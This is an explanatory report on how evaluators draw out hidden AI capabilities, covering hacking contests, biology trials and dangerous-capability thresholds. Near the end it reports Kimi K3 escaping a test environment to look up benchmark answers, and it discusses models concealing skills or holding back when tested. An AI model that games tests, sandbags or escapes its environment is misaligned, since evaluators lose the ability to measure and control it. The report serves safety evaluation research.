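On the password-locked model, five examples in the prompt did about twice as well as fine-tuning the whole model, the opposite of what the 2024 results suggested. The fine-tuning scores also varied widely across five runs, so a tester who fine-tuned only once could easily have concluded that the model lacked the skill. On the circuit-broken model, the five examples did much worse than the other methods. Testers do not know what is limiting a real model's performance, so it is safer to try several methods and report the best result.

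### Gains measured in computing power

Experiments with hidden skills show whether a method can reach a known ceiling, but not how much elicitation adds to an ordinary model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, using other researchers' results and a measure they called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing *C* reaches a certain score with an improvement such as access to a calculator, and an unimproved model would need *C*′ to reach the same score, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

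For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computing. The gain on those benchmarks was therefore at least 20. Some of the other estimates were:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
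|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
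| Training on human feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

These figures help distinguish latent capabilities from absent ones. A capability may seem absent because it appears to need a model trained with 20 times as much computing, when a cheap improvement to an existing model would be enough. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, and 0.1% of that is $50,000, which a small company could afford.

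However, a gain of 20 on one benchmark does not make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute, because more training compute tends to help with most tasks, while a calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic. The estimates also come mostly from papers that introduced successful techniques, and nobody knows how far the gains add up when developers combine the techniques. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and did not have high confidence in any single estimate.

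METR (2024) ran an experiment using 195 fairly easy tasks for AI agents. In a simple harness, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time. The version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time in the same harness. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the eight-point increase was not statistically significant.

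METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently. It still expected substantial room for improvement, partly because its staff could not retrain GPT-4 freely. METR's conclusion is clearly not a general rule, because changing two settings in 2026 nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A likely reason is that GPT-4 could not make much use of a better harness. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and newer models can keep making progress for far longer.

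### Reading a curve of score against effort

A test with a single token limit measures a model's performance only at that limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured performance over a wider range by giving models much larger token budgets than usual. In the main experiment, they ran six models on five benchmarks. The models could submit an answer, think again and submit another. In half of the attempts, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right.

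| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
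| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget. TerminalBench's small gain is misleading because its budget limit rose by only about a third. Per tenfold increase, performance improved at roughly the same rate as on FrontierMath, though both rates are uncertain.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in tokens improved performance on simulated hacking by about the same amount. This appears as a straight rising line on the scale testers usually use for tokens, where each step to the right multiplies the number by ten.

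AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that if a model's score is still rising when a test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. For example, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, leading models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take humans about 2 hours. With a limit of 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

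It can be hard to tell whether a curve has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the slope at the end of each curve as

(score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

and called the remaining growth weak if this came to less than one percentage point per tenfold increase. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, a curve counts as flat if the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. Each model made five attempts at each task in each condition, so on a benchmark with 100 tasks, 0.3 points is one or two successes in 500 attempts. On FrontierMath's 12 problems, a single late success adds 1.7 points and turns a flat curve into a rising one. Their label is a description of the curve and not a statistical test, so a tester should treat a borderline result as unknown.

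Even a clearly flat curve shows only that more effort of the same kind has stopped helping. On HealthBench, all six models had leveled off by 16,000 tokens, and the test stopped nearly all their attempts because the model kept giving much the same answer. But when the researchers split the same total budget among ten separate attempts, the share of tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%, because the models had been getting stuck on their early ideas. A user would benefit from the ten attempts only if they could tell which answer was best.

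*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that once a long session gains less than 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in tokens, it is better to spend further tokens on new attempts. The threshold is the rate at which independent attempts improve the best result. If one person makes ten independent attempts at a task and another makes one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. The odds are therefore ten to one that the first person has the best attempt, which corresponds to a 400-point lead on the Elo scale used in chess. The paper used Elo ratings to measure four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All the systems kept improving over the whole range, but their gains eventually fell below the 400-point rate.

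The gain from a larger budget also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether their answers were right, and 8.3 when they did not. Even without feedback, a model got credit if any of its submissions was correct. A larger budget would probably help less on a milestone with no reliable way to check answers.

AISI found that the token budget an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and work lasting weeks takes billions. If an unattempted milestone would take a person several weeks, an agent's failure at 10 million tokens is almost no evidence that it lacks the capability. AISI has checked this relationship only for software and hacking tasks, and the tokens needed varied a good deal from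 task to task.

### What published evaluations report

Readers can place a published failure on such a curve only if they know which model the researchers tested and how. The audit that Gringras and Salahshoor first released in May 2026 shows that papers often omit these details. Where the full text was available, 18% of papers gave the date of testing. Of the papers on models that can reason before answering, 21% reported whether reasoning was turned on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, about 1%, reported every setting that applied to their model.

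The models tested were often old as well. In early 2026, papers still used GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as their main model more often than any other. The typical gap between the model tested and the best one available grew by about four points a year on Epoch's capability index, roughly half the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

The size of that gap is less certain than its direction. When a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, which put the median paper 10.5 points behind. Assuming a year instead reduces the median gap to 3.8 points, and it was 3.5 points among the 746 papers with known test dates. Those papers may be more careful than most, but the usual gap could well be smaller than the headline figure.

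The audit also compared how outdated the models were in papers with negative and positive conclusions, and found no clear difference. This weakens the idea that old models explain most reports of AI failing, but isn't conclusive, because researchers may give older models easier tasks and the comparison ignored prompts and tools. The audit provides stronger evidence that published failures are poorly documented than that they are wrong.

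### Revealing an ability or creating one

Password-locked models probably make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers first trained the models to do the task well and then taught them to hide that ability, so a small change could undo the hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues tried a harder case with tiny models that learned a simple task and its lock together from the start. Recovering the skill took two to four times as many examples, though the number was still small.

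Many unattempted milestones would need a model to combine skills it has never used together. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 1,250 attempts, so a tester would probably never see it succeed. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. It is debatable whether the training revealed this ability or created it, since the ability was not hidden behind a password.

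Training can also teach a model something it did not know. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent capability and a model without it can score the same before training, and both can improve afterwards. Prompts raise the same difficulty. Greenblatt and colleagues say that asking a model to act as a professional translator can reveal its French, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary supplies the knowledge itself.

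Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly draws out those it already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the finding by Yue and colleagues (2025) that models without this training catch up with trained ones when both get many attempts at each problem, which suggests that training mainly makes existing solutions more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested this on 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, but longer training also produced a modest real gain in reasoning. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities a model already has but may add new ones near the edge of its competence.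 Training on a stronger model's answers can extend a model's abilities.

These results suggest a practical test for whether training revealed an ability or created it:

1. Sample the original model many times before training it, and check its reasoning as well as its answers. If correct solutions appear more often than guessing would produce, the model already had some of the ability. The token limit must be generous, because untrained models tend to write longer answers. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) warns that a tight limit cuts off more of their attempts and can distort the comparison.
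2. If no correct solutions appear, train the model on a few examples from one part of the task and test it on parts that the examples say nothing about. Twenty questions about biology cannot teach a model law. If its law answers improve sharply, it probably knew the law already.
3. Give the same training to a similar model that is known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill.
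4. Measure how much the model had to learn. Donoway and colleagues propose adding up, over all the training examples, how much worse the model predicted each answer when it first saw it than the finished model predicts new ones.

To illustrate the measure in the last step, suppose two models each train on 1,000 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, which gives a loss of 2 bits per answer (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice), and both finish at 0.5 bits. If one reaches 0.5 bits after ten questions, its total loss above that final level is about 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. If the other improves steadily over all 1,000, its total is about 750 bits. The first model probably had the ability already, while the second had to learn it. A low total doesn't prove that a model already had the ability, since it can learn a simple new rule, or just the right format for its answers, from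 very few examples.

The first step can give good evidence that an ability was already there, but it is much less reliable for showing that it was not. By the rule of three, a model that fails 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of nearly 5%, and the model in the 20-step example would almost certainly fail all 64.

The distinction between uncovering an ability and adding one matters less when outsiders can train the model. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with the money and skill can fine-tune it, so a dangerous ability that costs $5,000 to add is nearly as worrying as one the model already had. If users can only send prompts to the model, they can't get an ability that requires new training unless the company adds it or someone steals the weights.

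## Dangerous-capability evaluations: hacking compared with biology

Anyone can enter an AI agent in a hacking contest and publish the result, but almost nobody is allowed to try to show that AI can help make a biological weapon. Outsiders have therefore been able to check findings that a model is bad at hacking, and some of the early findings were badly wrong. Similar findings about biology usually go unchallenged.

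### Early hacking tests

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. Meta reported a 5% success rate at exploiting buffer overflows, which occur when a program writes past the end of its reserved memory, and 24% on a harder group of tasks, advanced memory corruption. Project Zero, Google's security research team, then gave a model better tools in Project Naptime and scored 100% and 76%, respectively. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe Google's changes as straightforward.

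The same thing happened with InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of capture-the-flag puzzles. Petrov and Volkov report that the best earlier score with GPT-4o was 40%. Their group, Palisade Research, raised it to 92% with the same model after five weeks of work on the harness.

The ability was therefore already present, and a small team could draw it out in a few weeks. But we can't tell from these two cases how often early tests are this far off, because a team that found no improvement would probably not have published.

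### Palisade's two contests

Palisade next invited outsiders to look for better harnesses. It held a contest called AI vs. Humans on March 14–16, 2025, with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, and a $7,500 prize pool. AI agents working without human help competed against human teams for 48 hours on 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge.

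| Agent | Challenges solved (of 20) | Overall rank | Known preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | About 500 hours on a custom harness |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 21 | Ready-made agent with a new prompt |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | Not published |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 33 | 17 hours |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | Not published |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | Not published |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 66 | Harness from the InterCode-CTF work |

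Palisade had expected much less. Judging by older puzzles of the same kind, it had set the difficulty at a level where it expected React&Plan to solve about half the challenges. If it had published that estimate instead of holding a contest, readers would have believed AI was far worse at these puzzles than it was.

A crowd was not strictly necessary for the result, although Petrov and Volkov credit crowdsourcing with it. Palisade's other entry, a commercial coding agent with a suitable prompt, did as well as any outside team. The benefit came from trying several different agents, and a contest is one way to ensure that. The tie at 19 also means the challenges were too easy to show how good the best agents were, or whether CAI's 500 hours had achieved anything that 17 hours had not.

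CAI's developers, at the security company Alias Robotics, won $750, about $1.50 for each hour they had put into the harness, which is too little to explain that much work. They also had a product to promote. Palisade had expected the same motive to attract other companies and invited nine startups that build AI hacking tools. None accepted, and most did not reply. Petrov and Volkov suggest that the startups had no need to prove themselves in public, either because they serve particular customers or because they already rank well in programs that pay for reports of real flaws. Palisade also invited two leading AI labs and three research groups, and one of each accepted. CAI's developers and three individuals asked to take part without a personal invitation. So even in a field with many capable people, a group's absence from a contest is weak evidence of what its tools can do.

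The AI agents did worse a week later at Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box contest that drew 8,129 human teams. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges, about a third, and finished 859th, ahead of about 89% of the teams. Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2.

That conclusion would be wrong, because the agents' effort was limited. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI's developers stopped it after three hours, when it was in 22nd place, while the human teams continued for days. About two-thirds of the challenges required connecting to other machines, which Palisade's harness could not do. Palisade's Claude Code agent had come second among the AI entries in the first contest but solved only 5 of the 62 challenges in the second. A reader who saw only that score could not tell that the missing connection was to blame.

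### Larger contests and stronger models

Alias Robotics kept entering contests in 2025 and let its agent, CAI, run for longer. In a contest on industrial control systems, CAI briefly led more than 1,200 teams and finished sixth, although its developers paused it halfway through. In Neurogrid, a contest for AI teams, it captured 41 of 45 flags and won $50,000. The organizers' scoreboards support the rankings, which matters because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues have a product to sell. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also conclude that puzzle contests now mostly reward speed, which makes their victories less impressive. They recommend contests in which teams attack each other's systems while defending their own, since an agent that is good at puzzles may still fail against an opponent who fights back.

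DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offered $29.5 million in prizes for systems that could find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. By DARPA's count, the seven finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted, repaired 43 of them and discovered 18 real ones. A team led by Georgia Tech won the $4 million first prize at the final in August 2025.

A government could sponsor this contest openly because defenders also need to find software flaws, and the software's owners can fix them. A contest to design dangerous pathogens would lack that advantage because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities within a few days.

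By April 2026, the strongest models were so good at hacking that the main question was who should have access to them. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had kept its new model from the public because it could give attackers previously unknown ways to break into nearly all major software.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Negative findings about hacking still appear, and one from July 2026 shows how quickly they can go out of date. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to become freely available for download. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models.

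One test, ExploitBench, used 41 recent flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser. K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

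K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. If its true success rate was 10%, a tester who ran only three attempts would have had a 73% chance of never seeing it succeed. The simulation was easier than most real attacks because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the private security company Irregular, attributes the remaining gap between open and closed models mostly to reliability over long operations, and less to knowledge. The Decoder suggests that K3's training data may have lacked attack material. US officials had accused Moonshot, K3's developer, of training it on answers from Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks.

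In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that it has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
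|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without removing attack material | 90.5% |

The government testers were probably right about K3 as it stood in July, but the base model was only about three months of further training away from solving most of Moonshot's tasks. On the rungs of effort from the first section, the ability was missing or weak with prompts and harnesses alone, but a well-equipped developer could bring it out with further training.

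Moonshot removed the attack material so that its free model would not add to what attackers could already do. This doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept most of its hacking ability. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and troubleshooting, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. The comparison is also a rare measurement of how far a public model falls short of a version its developer has already built. Now that the weights are public, someone with suitable data could probably restore some of the lost ability.

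### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI had faced the same problem in 2025 as it prepared to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models, which attackers could then retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the larger model for harmful tasks before release to see how capable it could become. The company simulated an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

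The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained it on biology problems while it used a web browser. The largest change was on a set of written questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score gave no information about what it knew. Human experts scored about 20%, and the retrained model scored higher than they did.

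On other tests, the model's maximum performance seemed lower. The model remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. It beat o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, by one point on one internal test and trailed it on the rest. It did about as well as o3 on tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit. Having several copies of the model vote on each answer did not help.

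OpenAI tried the same approach on hacking, training the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, but gained very little. The model had not been refusing these tasks, and a browser rarely helped. No other method the researchers tried added more than four percentage points. Without hints, the model scored 0% on the simulated networks. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and training on hacking puzzles did not fix them.

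This is a useful counterexample to InterCode-CTF, because a capable team looked for hidden hacking ability and found almost none. But it covers only one model and one set of methods. K3's large improvement a year later came from a much bigger model and broad training across hundreds of kinds of task. Results also depend on the test. In later tests by NIST, a US government agency, gpt-oss scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4 on one hacking benchmark (49.5% to 46.9%) and far lower on another (42.2% to 66.7%).

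According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help towards making a known threat. OpenAI then released the models.

This finding is much stronger than one based on prompting alone because few attackers could match the training methods behind it. But the company that tested the model's maximum capability also wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues also say they may have fallen short of that maximum because their training data was small and left out some relevant skills, their harnesses were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

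That last omission may not matter much. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets, yet the model did as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained on all of it. Like Moonshot's results, this suggests that moderate cuts to the training data do little to limit what a model can do.

### A laboratory trial with novices

All of these biology tests used written questions, which cannot show whether a person could do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five harmless tasks that resembled the steps needed to produce a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.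 The models had no safety filters, and the assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). A larger share of AI users succeeded at one of the three, growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), though the difference was not quite statistically significant. AI users also tended to get further through the procedures even when they did not finish.

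With only nine completions, the trial could easily have missed an important effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result is still some evidence against a large effect. A split of four to five is about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if AI doubles the odds. Someone who started with a 30% chance of a doubling and a 70% chance of no effect would therefore lower the chance of a doubling to about 15%. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

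The trial measured what ordinary novices got out of the models, so it doesn't show what the models could do for a skilled user. Participants had four hours of training in using AI. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs are an obvious way to ask what went wrong in an experiment. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. On a task that involved choosing DNA fragments, the models often gave wrong answers, which a novice would struggle to notice.

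Members of the AI group attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of about 11,000 hours in the laboratory. That is about 22 times CAI's 500 hours, but very little of it went into getting better performance from the models. Using AI more did not predict success at growing cells, so extra hours of the same kind would probably not have helped much. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, and point out that newer and more specialized models make fewer errors.

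Two organizations that funded the study, the Frontier Model Forum (an AI industry group) and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board that advised on its design and authorized publication. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, which limits how much anyone could have influenced the result. But unlike hacking evaluations, the study needed permission to be published. If a similar trial found that AI helped novices a lot, an advisory board might reasonably keep the details private, so the published record may lean towards reassuring results.

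### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and a model that reaches either calls for stronger safeguards. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns help with making existing weapons, and the upper one, CB-2, concerns help with making new ones. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of Anthropic's evidence, describes CB-2 as the point where a model could replace the very rare expertise that a well-funded team would need.

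When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in 2026, it decided to "treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", but not the capabilities at the higher threshold, CB-2. Nobody can safely demonstrate that a model helps people make a known weapon, so for CB-1 Anthropic takes precautions as though it does. For CB-2, it still relies on evidence that the models fall short.

It reached the same conclusion about the upper threshold for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of the main exercise for the newer model. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on a single scenario. Sixteen people worked on one about viruses that infect bacteria and another 16 on one about rare-earth metals, and graders scored their reports.

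Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and running analyses, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered. Its makers and others found something similar with research proposals, where AI models also judged quality badly.

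If every participant used the full 16 hours, the exercise took about 500 hours, roughly as long as one small company spent on its harness for hacking puzzles. The teams probably wasted some of that time, because they had serious trouble with the software and tools around the model. Anthropic did not necessarily attribute these problems to the model, so they may have caused an elicitation gap. A determined group could spend months fixing its tools and learning to compensate for the model's poor judgment.

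Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the upper threshold, but wanted to know what score would have counted as crossing it. He also doubted that this kind of test would give advance warning if someone found a way around the models' weaknesses. MCNAIR found that Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on tests with human participants, which are slow and expensive to repeat. The newest automated test it identified for the upper threshold dated from May 2026.

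Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists an update to how the company defines its threshold for new weapons, so the finding for Opus 5 may not mean quite the same thing as the later ones for Mythos.

Most outsiders could not rerun these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and that Fable, the public version, blocks some work in biology and hacking. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial medical or security research can apply to use Mythos. In August, Anthropic had reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too much harmless work, but Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that virology and toxicology were still barred. These rules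 are sensible protection against misuse, but they also mean that the people most likely to disprove a "not capable" finding need permission from the company that made the finding.

### Is hacking a fair guide to biology?

The amount of effort behind each finding varies a great deal, and so does who supplied it:

| Test | Who looked for the ceiling | Known effort |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | Palisade | Five weeks |
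| AI vs. Humans | Palisade and five outside teams | From a new prompt to 500 hours of preparation |
| Kimi K3, hacking | Two government institutes and Irregular, then Moonshot | Ten long attempts at one simulation, then about three months of development |
| gpt-oss, biology and hacking | OpenAI, with some outside tests | Simulated attacker with millions of dollars of computing |
| Novice trial, biology | 77 novices | About 11,000 hours of laboratory sessions |
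| Claude Mythos 5.2, biology | Anthropic and 32 participants | About 500 hours in the main exercise |

The hacking results are more reliable mainly because hacking is easy to practice. A computer can check a flag instantly. In one 2025 contest, CAI solved 44 challenges in eight and a half hours, or about one every 12 minutes. In the novice trial, even the simpler tasks took days.

Suppose that each attempt at a task has a 1% chance of success. Someone who can make one attempt every ten minutes could make about 8,000 in eight weeks and would almost certainly succeed. Someone who needs a week for each attempt could make only eight and would have about an 8% chance of succeeding. Both people have the same ability, but a test would probably detect it only in the first case.

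Hacking attempts are also cheap. Alias Robotics puts the cost of a billion tokens at $5,940 with a leading commercial model and $119 with its own system. At those prices, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens costs between $12 and $594. A biology trial needs a secure laboratory, safety training, supplies and months of staff time.

Hacking also has a large community of people who compete in public contests. One contest, Cyber Apocalypse, had 18,369 players, and Petrov and Volkov count hundreds of such contests a year. Many players compete for fun and publish their methods. Biology has amateurs too, but it has no tradition of public contests in handling dangerous organisms, nor should it.

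These differences are reasons to expect a larger gap in biology than in hacking between what tests find and what a model could do with the best possible elicitation. It would be a mistake, though, to estimate the size of that gap from the hacking results. Better software let the hacking agents use abilities they already had, but it cannot give a novice steady hands or make cells grow faster. On CyberSecEval 2's harder tasks, going from 24% to 76% multiplied the odds of success by ten. Applying the same factor to the novices with AI would raise their completion rate from 5% to about 35%, but nothing in the trial supports such a figure.

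The comparison is fairer for biology done on a computer. Hacking scores had risen because people removed an obstacle and added a tool, and the retrained gpt-oss model improved on written questions for the same reasons. A low score on a written biology test is therefore as suspect as an early hacking score, particularly if the model refused questions or lacked a browser.

Slow feedback from laboratory work limits attackers as well as testers. In AISI's experiments with large token budgets, extra effort helped models about half as much on hard questions when the models could not learn whether their answers were right. A lone novice faces the same problem with physical experiments, so the trial may be a reasonable guide to what such a person could have done with mid-2025 models. It is a poor guide to what a group with its own laboratory, trained staff and several years could do, because that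 group could get the feedback the novices lacked.

The evidence from hacking is therefore a good reason to distrust quick negative findings, but it does not show that models have undiscovered dangerous abilities in biology. Repeating the novice trial with current models and participants who had practiced using them for weeks would be much more informative than further comparisons with hacking.

### Persuasion and autonomous operation

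Developers and governments also worry that AI could manipulate people on a large scale. Persuasion falls between hacking and biology. Researchers can lawfully test it on volunteers. A conversation takes minutes, and a survey can measure any change of opinion straight afterwards. Hong and colleagues cite trials on political persuasion among the experiments whose results often differ from what benchmarks would suggest.

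But each measurement is noisy. To reliably detect whether one message persuades 53% of people when another persuades 50%, a researcher needs about 4,400 people in each group. Testing hundreds of strategies would be expensive, whereas a hacking agent can try hundreds in an afternoon. Surveys are also a weak substitute for studying the effects people worry about most, such as a changed vote months later or trust won over a long period. Ethical rules limit experiments on manipulation that might harm someone. Advertisers and political campaigns have strong reasons to learn what works, but also to keep it secret.

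Autonomous operation, meaning long work without human supervision, is more like hacking than biology. It takes place on computers, and developers have strong commercial reasons to improve their agents' performance, so an ability to work alone for many hours is unlikely to go unnoticed for long. Deciding whether that ability has reached a dangerous level is harder. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz, who had accepted Anthropic's conclusion on biology, disagreed with this one. Both had much the same evidence but differed over where the threshold should be.

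The more worrying form of autonomy is a model acting against its developer's wishes, and few people have a commercial reason to elicit that. Models sometimes do it unprompted. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online. A model that recognizes a test for this kind of ability might also hold back, a problem that hacking contests mostly avoid. Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may notice tests more often, than the company believes. The experiments with hidden skills suggest that further training can often recover an ability a model is concealing, but their designers knew there was something to find.

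## Offering rewards for demonstrations of dangerous capabilities

A developer that suspects its tests have missed a dangerous capability can offer money to anyone who demonstrates it. Petrov and Volkov proposed these elicitation bounties after AI agents did far better in their hacking contests than they had expected. They argue that a single team builds its own assumptions into a test, while competing teams are less likely to all make the same assumptions.

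Petrov and Volkov also expect bounties to be cheap. Hacking contests are already common, so a government agency would need to pay only for prizes and for coordinating an AI track, and might eventually be able to stop paying. A contest also supplies human results for comparison, which an evaluator would otherwise have to hire people to produce. They estimated from the Cyber Apocalypse data that AI agents could solve about half of the challenges that took a typical participant an hour.

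In late 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute offered a bounty for building tools to test AI systems, without requiring anyone to demonstrate harm. It wanted tests of risky autonomous behavior, such as a model copying itself across the internet, and harnesses that would improve agents' performance. Applicants first submitted a design. Those who went on to build a test received £2,000 for computing, and the institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for successful work, or £3,000 to £15,000 per task. By comparison, CAI's developers had earned about $1.50 an hour from Palisade's contest. The institute extended its deadline by two weeks because interest was higher than expected, so people were evidently willing to do this work at that price, though that does not show how good their work was.

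In 2023, Rethink Priorities studied a broader idea, the AI safety bounty, which rewards people for finding serious problems of any kind in an AI system. It is modeled on the bug bounty, in which software companies pay outsiders to find and privately report security flaws. Bug bounties attract roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money, and by 2022 the top 22 hackers on one platform, HackerOne, had each earned more than $1 million.

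The study predicted that AI bounties would uncover only a few new problems but described other benefits. Outsiders do not depend on the company for a salary, so they have less reason to go easy on it. Clear examples of AI going wrong might persuade policymakers to take the risks seriously. Bounties could also help evaluators find talented testers to hire.

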